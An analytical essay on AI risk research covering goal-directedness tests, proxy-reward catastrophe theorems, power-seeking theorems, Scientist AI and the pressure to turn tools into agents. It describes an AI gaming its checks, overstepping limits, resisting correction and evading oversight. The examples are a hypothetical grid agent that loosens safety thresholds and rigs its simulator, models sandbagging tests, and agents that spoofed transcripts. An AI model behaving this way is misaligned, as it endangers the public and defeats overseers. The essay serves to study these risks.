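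Observers choose how to describe a system's goals, but they can still test what each description predicts. "It wants cheese" and "it wants something yellow" describe an agent that seeks yellow cheese in a maze equally well until someone adds yellow plastic. An evaluator can use either of two descriptions if they agree about everything a system might do, but if they disagree about whether it would break into a server, she needs to test that. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* largely accepts this practical use of goal-directedness measures, provided that people state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. It recommends watching systems in realistic simulations instead of looking for a goal inside them.

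### How false positives and false negatives show themselves

An evaluator can usually expose a false positive by changing only the consequences of an action. When Arghal and colleagues put a locked door in the model's way, it fetched the key every time. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An evaluator who had seen only the locked door would have taken fetching the key as evidence of planning, although it was partly a habit.

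Changing how a task looks without making it harder or easier is just as useful. Arghal and colleagues did this by rotating and mirroring the grids, and the model did equally well. If its performance had collapsed, that would have suggested that it was reacting to familiar layouts. Both kinds of change would work on the scheduling assistant. The evaluator could tell it that the client's deputy no longer has access to the diary. If it keeps phoning the deputy, it is following a routine. She could also move the diary to unfamiliar software, and a planner should still try to book the meeting.

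False negatives are harder to detect, because a system with a goal can fail for many reasons, including mistaken beliefs. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map that Arghal and colleagues had reconstructed. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since any faulty map makes some bad moves look good. But a test of behaviour alone would have counted all these moves against the model, including those that made sense given where it mistakenly believed the goal was.

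A capable system might also fail on purpose if it can tell that it is being tested and that a high score would lead to restrictions. Possible signs are that the system can do the subtasks separately but not the full test, or that its internal activity contains a better answer than the one it gives. Neither sign proves intent. The GPT-4 models lost ability in the larger block task, and Leela's policy network computed winning sacrifices that it didn't play, but nobody suspects either of hiding anything. An evaluator also needs records that the system can't alter. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts examined after the Hugging Face attack were spoofed.

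## Weighing the case for concentrating on these systems

The case for concentrating risk research on consequentialist agents combines four claims. People want AI to achieve things that nobody can specify step by step, so they will reward it for outcomes. The outcomes they specify will never exactly match what they want. This mismatch does more harm as the system gets more capable. And almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to gain power, including power over the people who might correct it.

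The claim about what people want is the easiest to accept. A designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can still reward an agent for curing it, but she can't train the agent to imitate a cure that nobody has found. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) contrast consequentialist objectives with "deontological" ones, which score the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to copy people. They say that the great promise of superintelligence is its potential to do what people don't know how to do, and that this relies on consequentialist objectives.

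The claim about growing harm is much harder to establish. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most examples of reward hacking in earlier research are benign and that developers can typically fix the objective. If that pattern held as systems became more capable, developers would have more bugs to fix but would not face a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues try to prove that the pattern won't hold.

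### A designer who can't say exactly what she wants

In the paper's model, a designer's preferences are represented by a *true reward* $r^*$, which gives every outcome a score between −1 and 1. An outcome is a whole future history, such as everything a company's users will request and its software will log. The designer can't write $r^*$ down, so she gives the agent a proxy reward $\hat{r}$, which also depends only on the outcome. The agent learns how its environment responds to every possible policy and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

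Marklund and colleagues measure how much the proxy conveys about the designer's preferences as the *mutual information* between the two, $\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat{r})$, in bits. If the designer communicates through a fixed number of ratings or instructions, these must together contain at least that many bits. One choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit.

The paper defines catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network knows nothing about the world or about what anyone wants, so it will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The best expected score from such a policy is the *contemporary value* $V_0$, which stands for the world before anyone deploys the AI. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function is far more dangerous, because it understands the world perfectly and will change it to fit an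 arbitrary formula. The best expected score from such an objective is the *primordial value* $\overline{V}$. The paper is about situations where $\overline{V}$ is close to zero and $V_0$ is well above it.

An agent's performance counts as catastrophic if its expected score is below a threshold $V^\dagger$ somewhere between the two. This is broader than the ordinary meaning. If the threshold is close to $V_0$, an agent can be "catastrophic" by doing slightly worse than no agent at all. Because the expected score is an average, an agent can also do very well half the time and still count as catastrophic. For example, an agent with an even chance of scoring 0.9 or 0 averages 0.45, which is below a threshold of 0.5.

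The paper's main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The contemporary value is what the grid delivers under human management. An agent that acted at random would do little damage, because getting a code change accepted takes skill. A highly capable agent, however, might maximise a proxy that rewards fewer outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes its tests. It earns an excellent proxy reward while putting the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

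The designer could easily forbid changes to the simulator once she had thought of them. Marklund and colleagues agree that she can patch any particular failure after someone identifies it, but they claim that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

Theorem 1 puts a number on that claim. If the agent's expected performance is at or above the threshold, then

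$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat{r}) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{b} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-b}\right]$$

The baseline term $b$ is $\overline{V}$ plus half the standard deviation of the corresponding score. $b$ is small when maximising a random objective reliably leads to an outcome worth almost nothing.

The term in square brackets is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. Here it grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, so it is larger when safe outcomes are rarer.

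The remaining quantity, $p$, measures *attainability*. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a fully informed agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over all the environments the agent might be in. In the theorem, $p$ is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If $p$ is low, the designer needs a contingency plan, which has to list roughly $1/p$ safe outcomes.

A toy version of the proof shows why the two factors multiply. All outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer has to write the proxy before anyone knows which one. The agent will choose the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward, so a safe outcome must rank highest in enough groups to reach the threshold on average. Information about one group doesn't help to specify another, so the designer has to supply the bits for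 each group separately.

Take a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01. The bracket is then

$$0.5\log_2 50 + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.82 - 0.49 = 2.33 \text{ bits.}$$

If attainability is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, about the length of a short novel. The designer could supply that much information through 2.3 million perfectly informative choices between pairs of outcomes, which a large company could afford to collect. If attainability is one in a trillion, the bound is about 290 gigabytes, and everyone on Earth would have to make about 290 such choices to supply it.

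The baseline matters much less, since cutting it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the bracket only to 5.6 bits. In calculations like these, attainability therefore almost entirely determines whether the requirement is "prohibitive", and nobody has measured attainability for a real task.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers. They think specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracket measures the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, not the size of that outcome's logs. By the paper's analysis, if one random outcome in a hundred is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 6.6 bits, however long its logs are. It would take a terabyte only if about one outcome in $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ were safe. That could be true, since almost every possible string of log data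 is gibberish, but it is an extra assumption about how rare safe outcomes are.

### Testing the assumptions

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so telling the agent that a blackout on Monday is bad would tell it nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Real preferences have far more structure, and Marklund and colleagues name the assumption as a limitation.

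Theorem 2 allows for an extreme form of generalisation. It assumes that outcomes fall into cells, and that the true reward is the same throughout a cell but independent between cells. Learning the true reward of one outcome therefore reveals the true reward of every outcome in its cell. The bound has the same form as before, except that $p$ is now the attainability of the most attainable cell.

Marklund and colleagues doubt that this would help much. They consider an environment without chance events in which similar outcomes are attainable together, so the agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none of them. A cell is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the bound doesn't change.

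The bound is much lower if outcomes in a cell are attainable independently. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with its own one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that the agent can reach at least one of them is 63%, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7. The theorem gives only a minimum, so four bits may not be enough. But the case against generalisation depends on an assumption about which outcomes are attainable together.

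Reality is probably somewhere between these cases. "No serious blackout this year" covers a huge number of histories, and a competent agent could reach some of them in almost any weather. But they include histories in which the agent has locked the human operators out of the control room. A cell this broad is easy to reach, but the histories in it are unlikely to be equally good. This supports the paper's conclusion, although its theorems don't capture the point.

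The model also assumes that the designer's preferences are independent of which outcomes are attainable and that, given those preferences, the proxy contains no further information about the environment. Real designers know a great deal about where their systems will work. A grid company knows its own grid, and people mostly want things they know are possible, such as reliable electricity. If a designer knew exactly which outcomes the agent could reach, she wouldn't need a contingency plan, and the bound in the worked example would fall to 2.3 bits. The factor $1/p$ in effect reflects her uncertainty about what the agent will be able to do.

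Finally, the agent in Theorem 1 knows its environment completely and finds the best possible policy. Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but they concede that a model with frozen weights isn't explicitly optimising an objective once it is in use. The theorem applies to a deployed model only if training has made the model behave as though it were maximising the proxy, and Byrnes and the critics of deceptive alignment disagree about whether training does this.

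### Limiting capability

Theorem 3, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, is about agents that optimise less hard. It starts from $P_0$, an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and shifts probability towards policies with a higher expected proxy reward $\hat{f}(\pi)$:

$$\hat{P}_\lambda(\pi) \ \propto\ P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda \hat{f}(\pi)}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. Suppose there are two policies, with proxy rewards of 1 and 0. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent picks either with equal probability. It picks the higher-scoring policy 73% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and 99.995% of the time at $\lambda = 10$.

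According to the theorem, however few bits the designer can convey, the agent beats the contemporary value on average for some proxy and some pressure above zero. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may be better than others. In the proof, the proxy is a weak signal of the true reward mixed with much more random noise, and a slight push towards whatever scores well on it does slightly more good than harm.

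Marklund and colleagues claim more than they prove when they say their result shows that the right limit on capability yields valuable outcomes. The theorem guarantees an improvement of unknown, possibly tiny, size and gives no way to find the right limit for a given proxy. It does show that a flawed objective can be better than none. Developers already apply limits of this kind when they keep a model close to its pretrained version during RL or stop training early. But these limits make an agent less likely to find the cure for cancer, which was the reason for rewarding outcomes.

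### What ongoing correction would change

The paper's other proposed remedy is to keep updating the proxy. The designer can give feedback as she watches the agent work, and the agent can ask her about outcomes it is unsure of or learn what she wants from its surroundings. The theorems don't cover these methods because they assume the proxy is fixed before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues do not settle when updating the proxy would prevent a catastrophe.

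Waiting until the agent has found out which group of outcomes is attainable could greatly reduce the information the designer has to supply. In the toy version with a million groups, she needed millions of bits because she didn't know which group that would be, so most of her plan covered situations that would never arise. If she can wait, she only has to identify a safe outcome in the attainable group, which takes a few bits.

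But she has to notice and understand the problem while she can still reverse it. The grid agent had altered the simulator, so her tests would have shown nothing wrong. The agent also has to let her make the change. If it expects her to tighten the safety thresholds again, her correction is a setback by its current proxy. Ongoing correction is therefore a good answer to the theorems only if capable agents don't tend to protect their own power.

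### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that consequentialist agents would seek power, because many different final goals favour the same intermediate ones. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) gives a simplified account of the result.

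Their agent moves between a finite number of states. It earns a reward $R$ in each one, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The power of a state $s$ is how well the agent could expect to do from there on, averaged over what the rewards might be:

$$\mathrm{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R$ is the total discounted reward from acting optimally. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when the agent gives heavy weight to distant rewards.

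Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward. An agent that has entered a room with two further states can settle in whichever is better, so its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards.

The theorem holds even when rewards aren't spread evenly like this, because it counts the ways of swapping rewards between states. For example, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the shutdown state and the two states in the room in six ways. In four of them, the highest reward is in the room, so an agent that cares about the long run would choose the room. If the room had 99 states instead of two, it would contain the highest reward in 99% of the assignments. Turner and colleagues prove that when one state offers a relabelled copy of everything another offers,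 at least as many swaps favour the state with more options as favour the other. Since shutdown usually offers a single option, most reward functions favour avoiding it.

They also conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. This is the part that matters most for catastrophe, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

### Tarsney's more general version

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the discounted rewards and uses decision trees, in which an agent moves through choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. At any point, the plans open to the agent determine a set of *lotteries*, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

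He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which means it gives each outcome a number and picks the lottery with the highest average. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws these numbers at random, subject to three conditions. No outcome is more likely than another to get a high number, no set of numbers is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent to everything. He then asks how such an agent would choose between two positions, under four definitions of one position having more power than the other.

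| Definition | The position with more power | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | offers every lottery the other offers, and more | more likely to take it than not |
| Interiority | extends what the other offers in every direction | almost certain to take it |
| Permuted inclusion | would offer everything the other does, and more, after relabelling the outcomes | at least as likely to take it as the other |
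| Permuted interiority | would extend what the other offers in every direction after relabelling | more likely to take it than not |

Survival fits the definition of inclusion fairly well. An agent that stays switched on can usually choose to do nothing, so it keeps the lottery it would have had after shutdown and gains others. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore it. Money, energy and computing power come close to interiority if they help with whatever the agent wants, although Tarsney notes that this involves much idealisation.

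Most real choices open some options and close others, and here the theory often makes no prediction. Tarsney proves that, without further assumptions about the agent's goals, no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. In his example, the agent can either rule out one outcome or make one outcome more likely. With ten possible outcomes, ruling one out leaves the other nine equally likely, while favouring one gives it a probability of 25% and each of the others about 8%. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome does best by ruling that outcome out, which guarantees that it will be satisfied. An agent that wants only one outcome does better by favouring it, because its chance of success is 25% instead of 11%. Ranking the two options by power therefore can't predict both choices.

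The exception is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better than that, and being close to it is almost as attractive. How much an agent would risk for it depends on what the agent expects if it doesn't try. Suppose complete success is worth 1 to the agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. If it expects 0.6 from leaving things alone, it will try once its chance of success is above 60%, and if it expects 0.95, it will wait until that chance is above 95%. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and may predict rather little in a world of many competing powers like today's.

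### Whether the result is trivial

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that some definitions of "power" make the claim true but uninteresting. If the word means the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything, then of course power is useful. Tarsney admits that his results on inclusion and interiority are elementary, but replies that they also predict that an agent will risk a bad outcome to gain power in the sense of interiority, if the risk is small enough. The same results support the more specific claims about survival and information, which are not true by definition.

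According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that when little is known about how designers choose an agent's goals, only a few tendencies follow: keeping options open, preserving current goals and leaving less to chance. Seeking power over people is not among them. Gallow even suggests that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

This shorter list is less reassuring than it looks, because an agent that preserves its current goals has a reason to resist correction, and the answer to Marklund and colleagues depends on that correction. The agent could also keep people as partners while preventing any of them from changing its objective.

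### How much power, and for which agents

Thorstad's central objection is that the theorems establish something weaker than the argument for catastrophe needs. That argument requires what he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue some goal so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, but that doesn't mean he wants to rule the world. Similarly, the theorems may show that agents tend to avoid shutdown, but an agent may value staying on without being willing to cause a catastrophe for it.

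Tarsney's analysis of absolute power is the best reply, since it identifies conditions under which an agent would seek it. But it applies only to agents with nothing else at stake. Thorstad points out that most people would turn down world domination because it doesn't appeal to them. Tarsney accepts that an agent might be averse to seeking power, but argues that if we know nothing about its preferences, an attraction to power is just as likely, so on balance agents may still lean towards power. However, developers will presumably train agents to be averse to seeking power.

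The theorems treat goals as though designers had picked them blindly, an assumption Thorstad calls *designer neutrality*. He imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these acts would favour something other than helping, but nobody would conclude from this that a moderately decent agent is likely to harm her.

An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares has the same weakness. Their agent divides resources between regions of the universe and strips a region it cares little about whenever it can use the resources better elsewhere. As Thorstad observes, designers could make the agent care a lot about the region where people live, and it would then move resources there.

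Thorstad says that anyone who thinks designers will struggle to choose the right reward has to argue for it. Marklund and colleagues have since supplied such an argument. Their designer puts as much information about her preferences into the proxy reward as she can, but she can't put in enough. Their theorems give a reason to expect agents to have wrong goals, and the power-seeking theorems give a reason to expect such agents to seek power. The combined argument is only as strong as its assumptions about attainability and independent rewards, but it answers the objection that the case for risk depends on careless designers.

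Another of Thorstad's objections exposes a flaw in arguments that count states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders of the original argument about shutdown could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. But then the number of states doesn't tell us what the agent will do, and the original argument fails too. If they instead accept that agents would go to Dreamland, developers have an easy way to switch those agents off.

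Tarsney's notion of inclusion avoids this problem because it compares the options themselves. If an agent can enter Dreamland later, staying outside keeps every option in Dreamland and adds others, however many states Dreamland has. The objection therefore succeeds against counting states but doesn't refute the simpler argument for keeping options open.

Thorstad also objects that the agents in these models are wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to appreciate the reasons not to. Existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. A partial reply is that an agent can understand a reason without acting on it. The grid agent could explain why people dislike blackouts while it loosens the thresholds. Tarsney's results also allow for any ranking of outcomes, including a moral one, and an agent that wanted to end hunger would find power useful too. But a morally motivated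 agent might do little harm with its power, and Tarsney says he hasn't shown that real agents will have random or harmful goals.

### Ideal utility maximisers that nobody will build

Another objection, from within AI safety, is that people don't behave like the agents in these proofs, which give every outcome a number and always choose the action with the highest average. People's preferences have gaps and depend on the situation, and reinforcement learning need not give a system one fixed ranking of outcomes either. If the most capable systems also lack such a ranking, the theorems describe a machine that nobody will build. Critics add that using this machine as the standard example of dangerous AI may do harm, because readers who reject the example may also dismiss the risk.

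The usual defence is that agents that don't maximise utility can be exploited. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit she started with and less money. Training or competition would then weed out such preferences until only utility maximisers remained. Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximisation throughout but says he is sceptical of arguments like this.

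One reason for doubt is that an agent whose preferences have gaps, rather than cycles, can avoid trading itself into a loss. Suppose an agent can't rank a holiday in Rome against one in Oslo, but prefers Rome with breakfast to Rome without. It might swap Rome with breakfast for Oslo, then Oslo for Rome without breakfast, and end up worse off. It can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. Following this rule doesn't require it to decide how Rome compares with Oslo, so it doesn't need a utility function that ranks everything.

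Most of the reasoning for concentrating on consequentialist agents doesn't depend on their being ideal maximisers. People can't fully specify the outcomes they want, so they will give an agent a flawed objective however it works internally. A more capable agent can do more harm with that objective, even if it doesn't fully optimise. The grid agent can cause a blackout as long as it searches well enough to discover that looser thresholds mean fewer outages and has no stronger reason to leave them alone.

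A weaker version of the argument about power still holds. People save money, look for allies and try to stay alive without having utility functions, because doing so helps with many plans. An agent with gaps in its preferences can also recognize that a larger set of options includes everything in the smaller one. But it no longer follows that almost every agent would take large risks for near-absolute power. For example, an agent that stops when a result is good enough may not seek even a second server.

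If a system is not an ideal maximiser, how dangerous it is depends on how far it will go for a slightly better result and whether it accepts correction along the way. Researchers can measure both, and developers can influence both through training. Hardly anyone would call the agents that hacked Hugging Face ideal maximisers, but they took extreme steps for the sake of a test.

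## Judging whether AI without goals of its own could replace them

Consequentialist agents are dangerous only if somebody builds them, and companies could avoid building them if AI without goals of its own could do the same useful work. An additional researcher might then do more good by improving that alternative than by studying how agents go wrong. The obvious candidate is *non-agentic AI*, which predicts or explains without choosing its outputs for their effects. Its advocates propose using it either to replace agents or to supervise agents that people build anyway. Supervision would make agents safer, but people would still need them, so research on agents would keep most of its value.

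### What Scientist AI is meant to avoid

The main proposal for AI without goals of its own is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace the danger to *implicit agency*, goal-directed behaviour that training produces without any designer specifying it. They think today's language models could acquire it in two ways. Pretraining on human text may teach a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and later training rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. LawZero (2026) lists flattery as a mild result and deception or resistance to shutdown as severe ones.

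Scientist AI is built around a *Predictor*, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true. It can forecast what a deceitful agent would do and what its own answers would lead to. But its training never depends on whether the consequences of its answers are good or bad for anyone, which is why Bengio and colleagues call it "disinterested". The Predictor would need an excellent world model, but it would lack the other half of a consequentialist agent, the step that picks an output because of what the output will cause.

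### One question, from raw text to answer

Suppose an electricity company wants to know whether a software patch is safe to install, and the vendor has announced that it is. This example combines a company's safety claim and a software patch, both of which Lu and Bengio (2026) use in *AI Safety* to explain the design.

**Marking claims as claims.** Before training, a process called *epistemic contextualisation* turns every source into statements that are either true or false. The announcement becomes "the vendor stated on 3 March that the patch is safe", which is true even if the patch is unsafe. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements count as facts. An ordinary language model learns from the announcement how to write similar ones, whereas the Predictor has to explain why the vendor made it. One possible explanation is that the patch is safe. A component called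 the Explainer proposes explanations for each claim, which must include the possibility that the claim is true.

**Training towards a posterior.** The *Bayesian posterior* is the probability that a statement should have, given some starting assumptions and all the data. The starting assumptions here favour simpler causal explanations, much as AIXI favours shorter programs. Suppose 80% of such patches are safe, and vendors announce that a patch is safe for 99% of the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones. Then

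$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{announced}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.99}{0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.81$$

so the announcement is worth almost nothing. If the patch then fails the company's own test, and unsafe patches are ten times as likely to fail it, the probability drops to 31%. The real Predictor would have no such table of figures. A neural network would estimate the probability directly, or the Explainer would suggest intermediate statements, such as "the patch delays a protective relay", and the Predictor would judge each one and average over several sets of them. An auditor could read those statements too.

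**Training never rewards the effects of an answer.** The company reads "31%" and delays the patch, but whether this prevents a blackout or ruins the vendor has no influence on the training that produced the answer. Bengio and colleagues also forbid less obvious kinds of feedback, such as choosing between two versions of the Predictor based on what happened after people used them. Developers may record what happened and add it to the data for a later training run, but only as more evidence for the Predictor to explain. An oracle for share prices might improve its score by moving the market, but the Predictor can't because its data are fixed before it makes any forecast.

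An answer can still change what it describes. A forecast that a bank will fail may start the run that ruins it, while a forecast that it will survive may also come true. The Predictor is trained to estimate what would follow from publishing each possible answer, and the software around it, called the *scaffold*, searches for one that would stay correct once published. When there are several, the choice between them affects what happens. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to explicit rules in the scaffold, which could select the safer answer.

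**Withholding risky answers.** Designers specify a harm, such as a major blackout. Before the scaffold releases an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate the probability $p$ of that harm with and without releasing it. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the *log-odds*, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by more than a set threshold. A rise from 1% to 3% adds about 1.1, so with a threshold of 0.5 the scaffold would withhold the answer. The warning about the patch would probably pass, since it makes a blackout less likely. A list of the substations that would fail first if someone exploited the flaw might be withheld.

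Because the guardrail measures increases in risk in log-odds, the same threshold would block an answer that raised the risk from one in a million to three in a million, but release one that raised it from 50% to 60%, which adds only 0.41. It would also release ten answers that each added 0.4, which together would take a 1% risk to 36%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that risk could build up this way, and say that anyone deploying the system would have to deal with it, for instance by giving the system a fixed budget of risk. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but it isn't when a doctor needs the answer in an emergency.

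### The safety bound and what it assumes

A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be honest by definition. Real training doesn't achieve an exact match, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely a dangerous Predictor is to emerge during training. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it with its own guardrail in place would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering.

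Their theorem limits that probability to at most the product of two numbers, *rarity* and *enrichment*. Rarity is the share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones of equal accuracy, taken at the accuracy level where that share is largest. Enrichment is the most that training could multiply that share. If rarity were one in a billion and enrichment were a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

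Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would be rare because it takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot that could slowly damage its users. For 100 people to be harmed, the Predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous messages to each of them. If 1% of equally accurate Predictors made any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be $10^{-20000}$.

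They present that figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Still, this seems to be the weakest part of the argument, because neural networks tend to make the same mistake in similar situations. Suppose a Predictor had learned that agreeing with a distressed person is always harmless. That one error could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and the share of dangerous Predictors might be closer to 1% than to $10^{-20000}$. They acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous Predictors could stop being rare if Predictors can easily make the harmful errors without losing accuracy.

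The argument for low enrichment is that training gets no signal about which Predictors would cause harm, so it doesn't directly favour the harmful ones. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes it. Bengio and colleagues say that the rest is algebra given that assumption, and that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. Researchers can't measure rarity just by sampling untrained networks, because almost none are accurate by luck. They can search for dangerous Predictors among trained ones of similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Like the theorems of Marklund and colleagues, this one depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

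The wider safety case also assumes that nobody chose the data or the starting assumptions to steer the result, and that the posterior itself is safe with the guardrail in place, which requires enough data to recognise the relevant hazards. The Explainer puts much of the reasoning into words, but the network could still encode beliefs that are missing from its explanations. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved that problem.

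They are also clear about what they leave out:

- *Misuse*: people can use honest answers to do harm.
- *Honest mistakes*: the Predictor may be wrong because it had too little data or computing power.
- *Agents built around the Predictor*: the bound covers the Predictor's own tendencies, not those of a larger system that acts on its forecasts.
- *Attacks and interactions*: they leave hostile inputs and groups of interacting Predictors to later work.

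In its announcement of the paper, LawZero claims that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This may be true of the Predictor, since the same training is supposed to make it both accurate and honest. But there could still be a trade-off between safety and usefulness, because the guardrail withholds answers that people wanted.

### What exists so far

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* presents a design and arguments, but it reports no trained Predictor. It gives requirements for contextualisation but no finished algorithm.

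Developing that missing algorithm is a large part of the work. A newspaper may report that an official denied a leaked memo's summary of a study. That report nests at least three claims, and the study's data may also be false. Bengio and colleagues propose treating most sources as claims unless there is good reason not to. But the Predictor would then see few direct facts about subjects such as politics or business, and it might learn only what people say about them. They expect it to do better than that, because one fact can explain what thousands of people said in different places, but they describe this as a premise that needs testing.

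How well a Predictor would perform is also unknown. Bengio and colleagues argue that converting the text loses no information, so a Predictor with the same architecture, data and computing power as a language model could in principle predict just as well, but they haven't shown this in an experiment. The design doesn't start from a pretrained language model, so LawZero can't inherit an existing model's abilities. It could fine-tune one on converted data as a cheaper experiment, and Bengio and colleagues say the results could count as evidence about the approach.

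LawZero now has money to find out. The governments of Canada and Germany jointly awarded it CAN$300 million (US$216 million) in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*. This probably lowers the marginal value of another general grant to LawZero. A small funder might do more by paying outside researchers to test the assumptions, for example whether a contextualised model distinguishes "people say the patch is safe" from "the patch is safe" on subjects where it has been given only claims.

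### Many bounded services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed another alternative in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. In his *services model*, many systems, each doing a bounded task, would together provide what people want from one general agent. An electricity company could use one service to forecast demand, another to propose a maintenance schedule and a third to check the schedule for faults, and none of them would need a lasting goal for the grid.

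Scientist AI's safety comes from how developers train one powerful system, while the safety of Drexler's proposal comes mainly from the limits on each task. Within those limits, a service can be a consequentialist agent, as a chess engine is within a game of chess, so his proposal doesn't require developers to give up reinforcement learning.

A common objection, which Nick Bostrom made in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is that building special software for every job in a modern economy would be infeasible, and that the jobs would change before anyone had finished. He concluded that software that can learn new jobs by itself would have a great advantage. Drexler answers that developing new services can itself be a service. A system that designs and trains a translation program doesn't need any goal beyond producing a good translation program.

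A harder problem arises when people connect the services. If the scheduling service can order the maintenance crews and adjust its plan when they are late, the company has something close to a general agent for running the grid, even if no single part looks like one. Drexler doesn't dismiss this. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". So the services model is better evidence that people could get general capability without one general agent than that they will choose to.

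### Why people turn tools into agents

AI that advises but doesn't act is usually called *tool AI*. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to explain the idea. Both a tool and an agent work out which action would score best on some measure, but the tool shows that action to a person, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky's tool still contains a consequentialist process, because it compares routes by their predicted results. It lacks only the step of carrying out the chosen action, which a programmer can add quickly.

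The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will keep turning AI tools into agents because agents do better. Part of his argument is economic. If a person's checks take half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the system's speed. As the AI improves, the person also becomes a source of mistakes. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, humans used to add a lot by choosing among the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, human errors decided more and more games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

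YouTube, for example, replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The work's lead author called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the same pressure coming from businesses that buy AI. A tool sends an email, but a business wants more satisfied customers and would rather not specify each email. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It), AI companies are already trying to make their systems agentic because their users want it.

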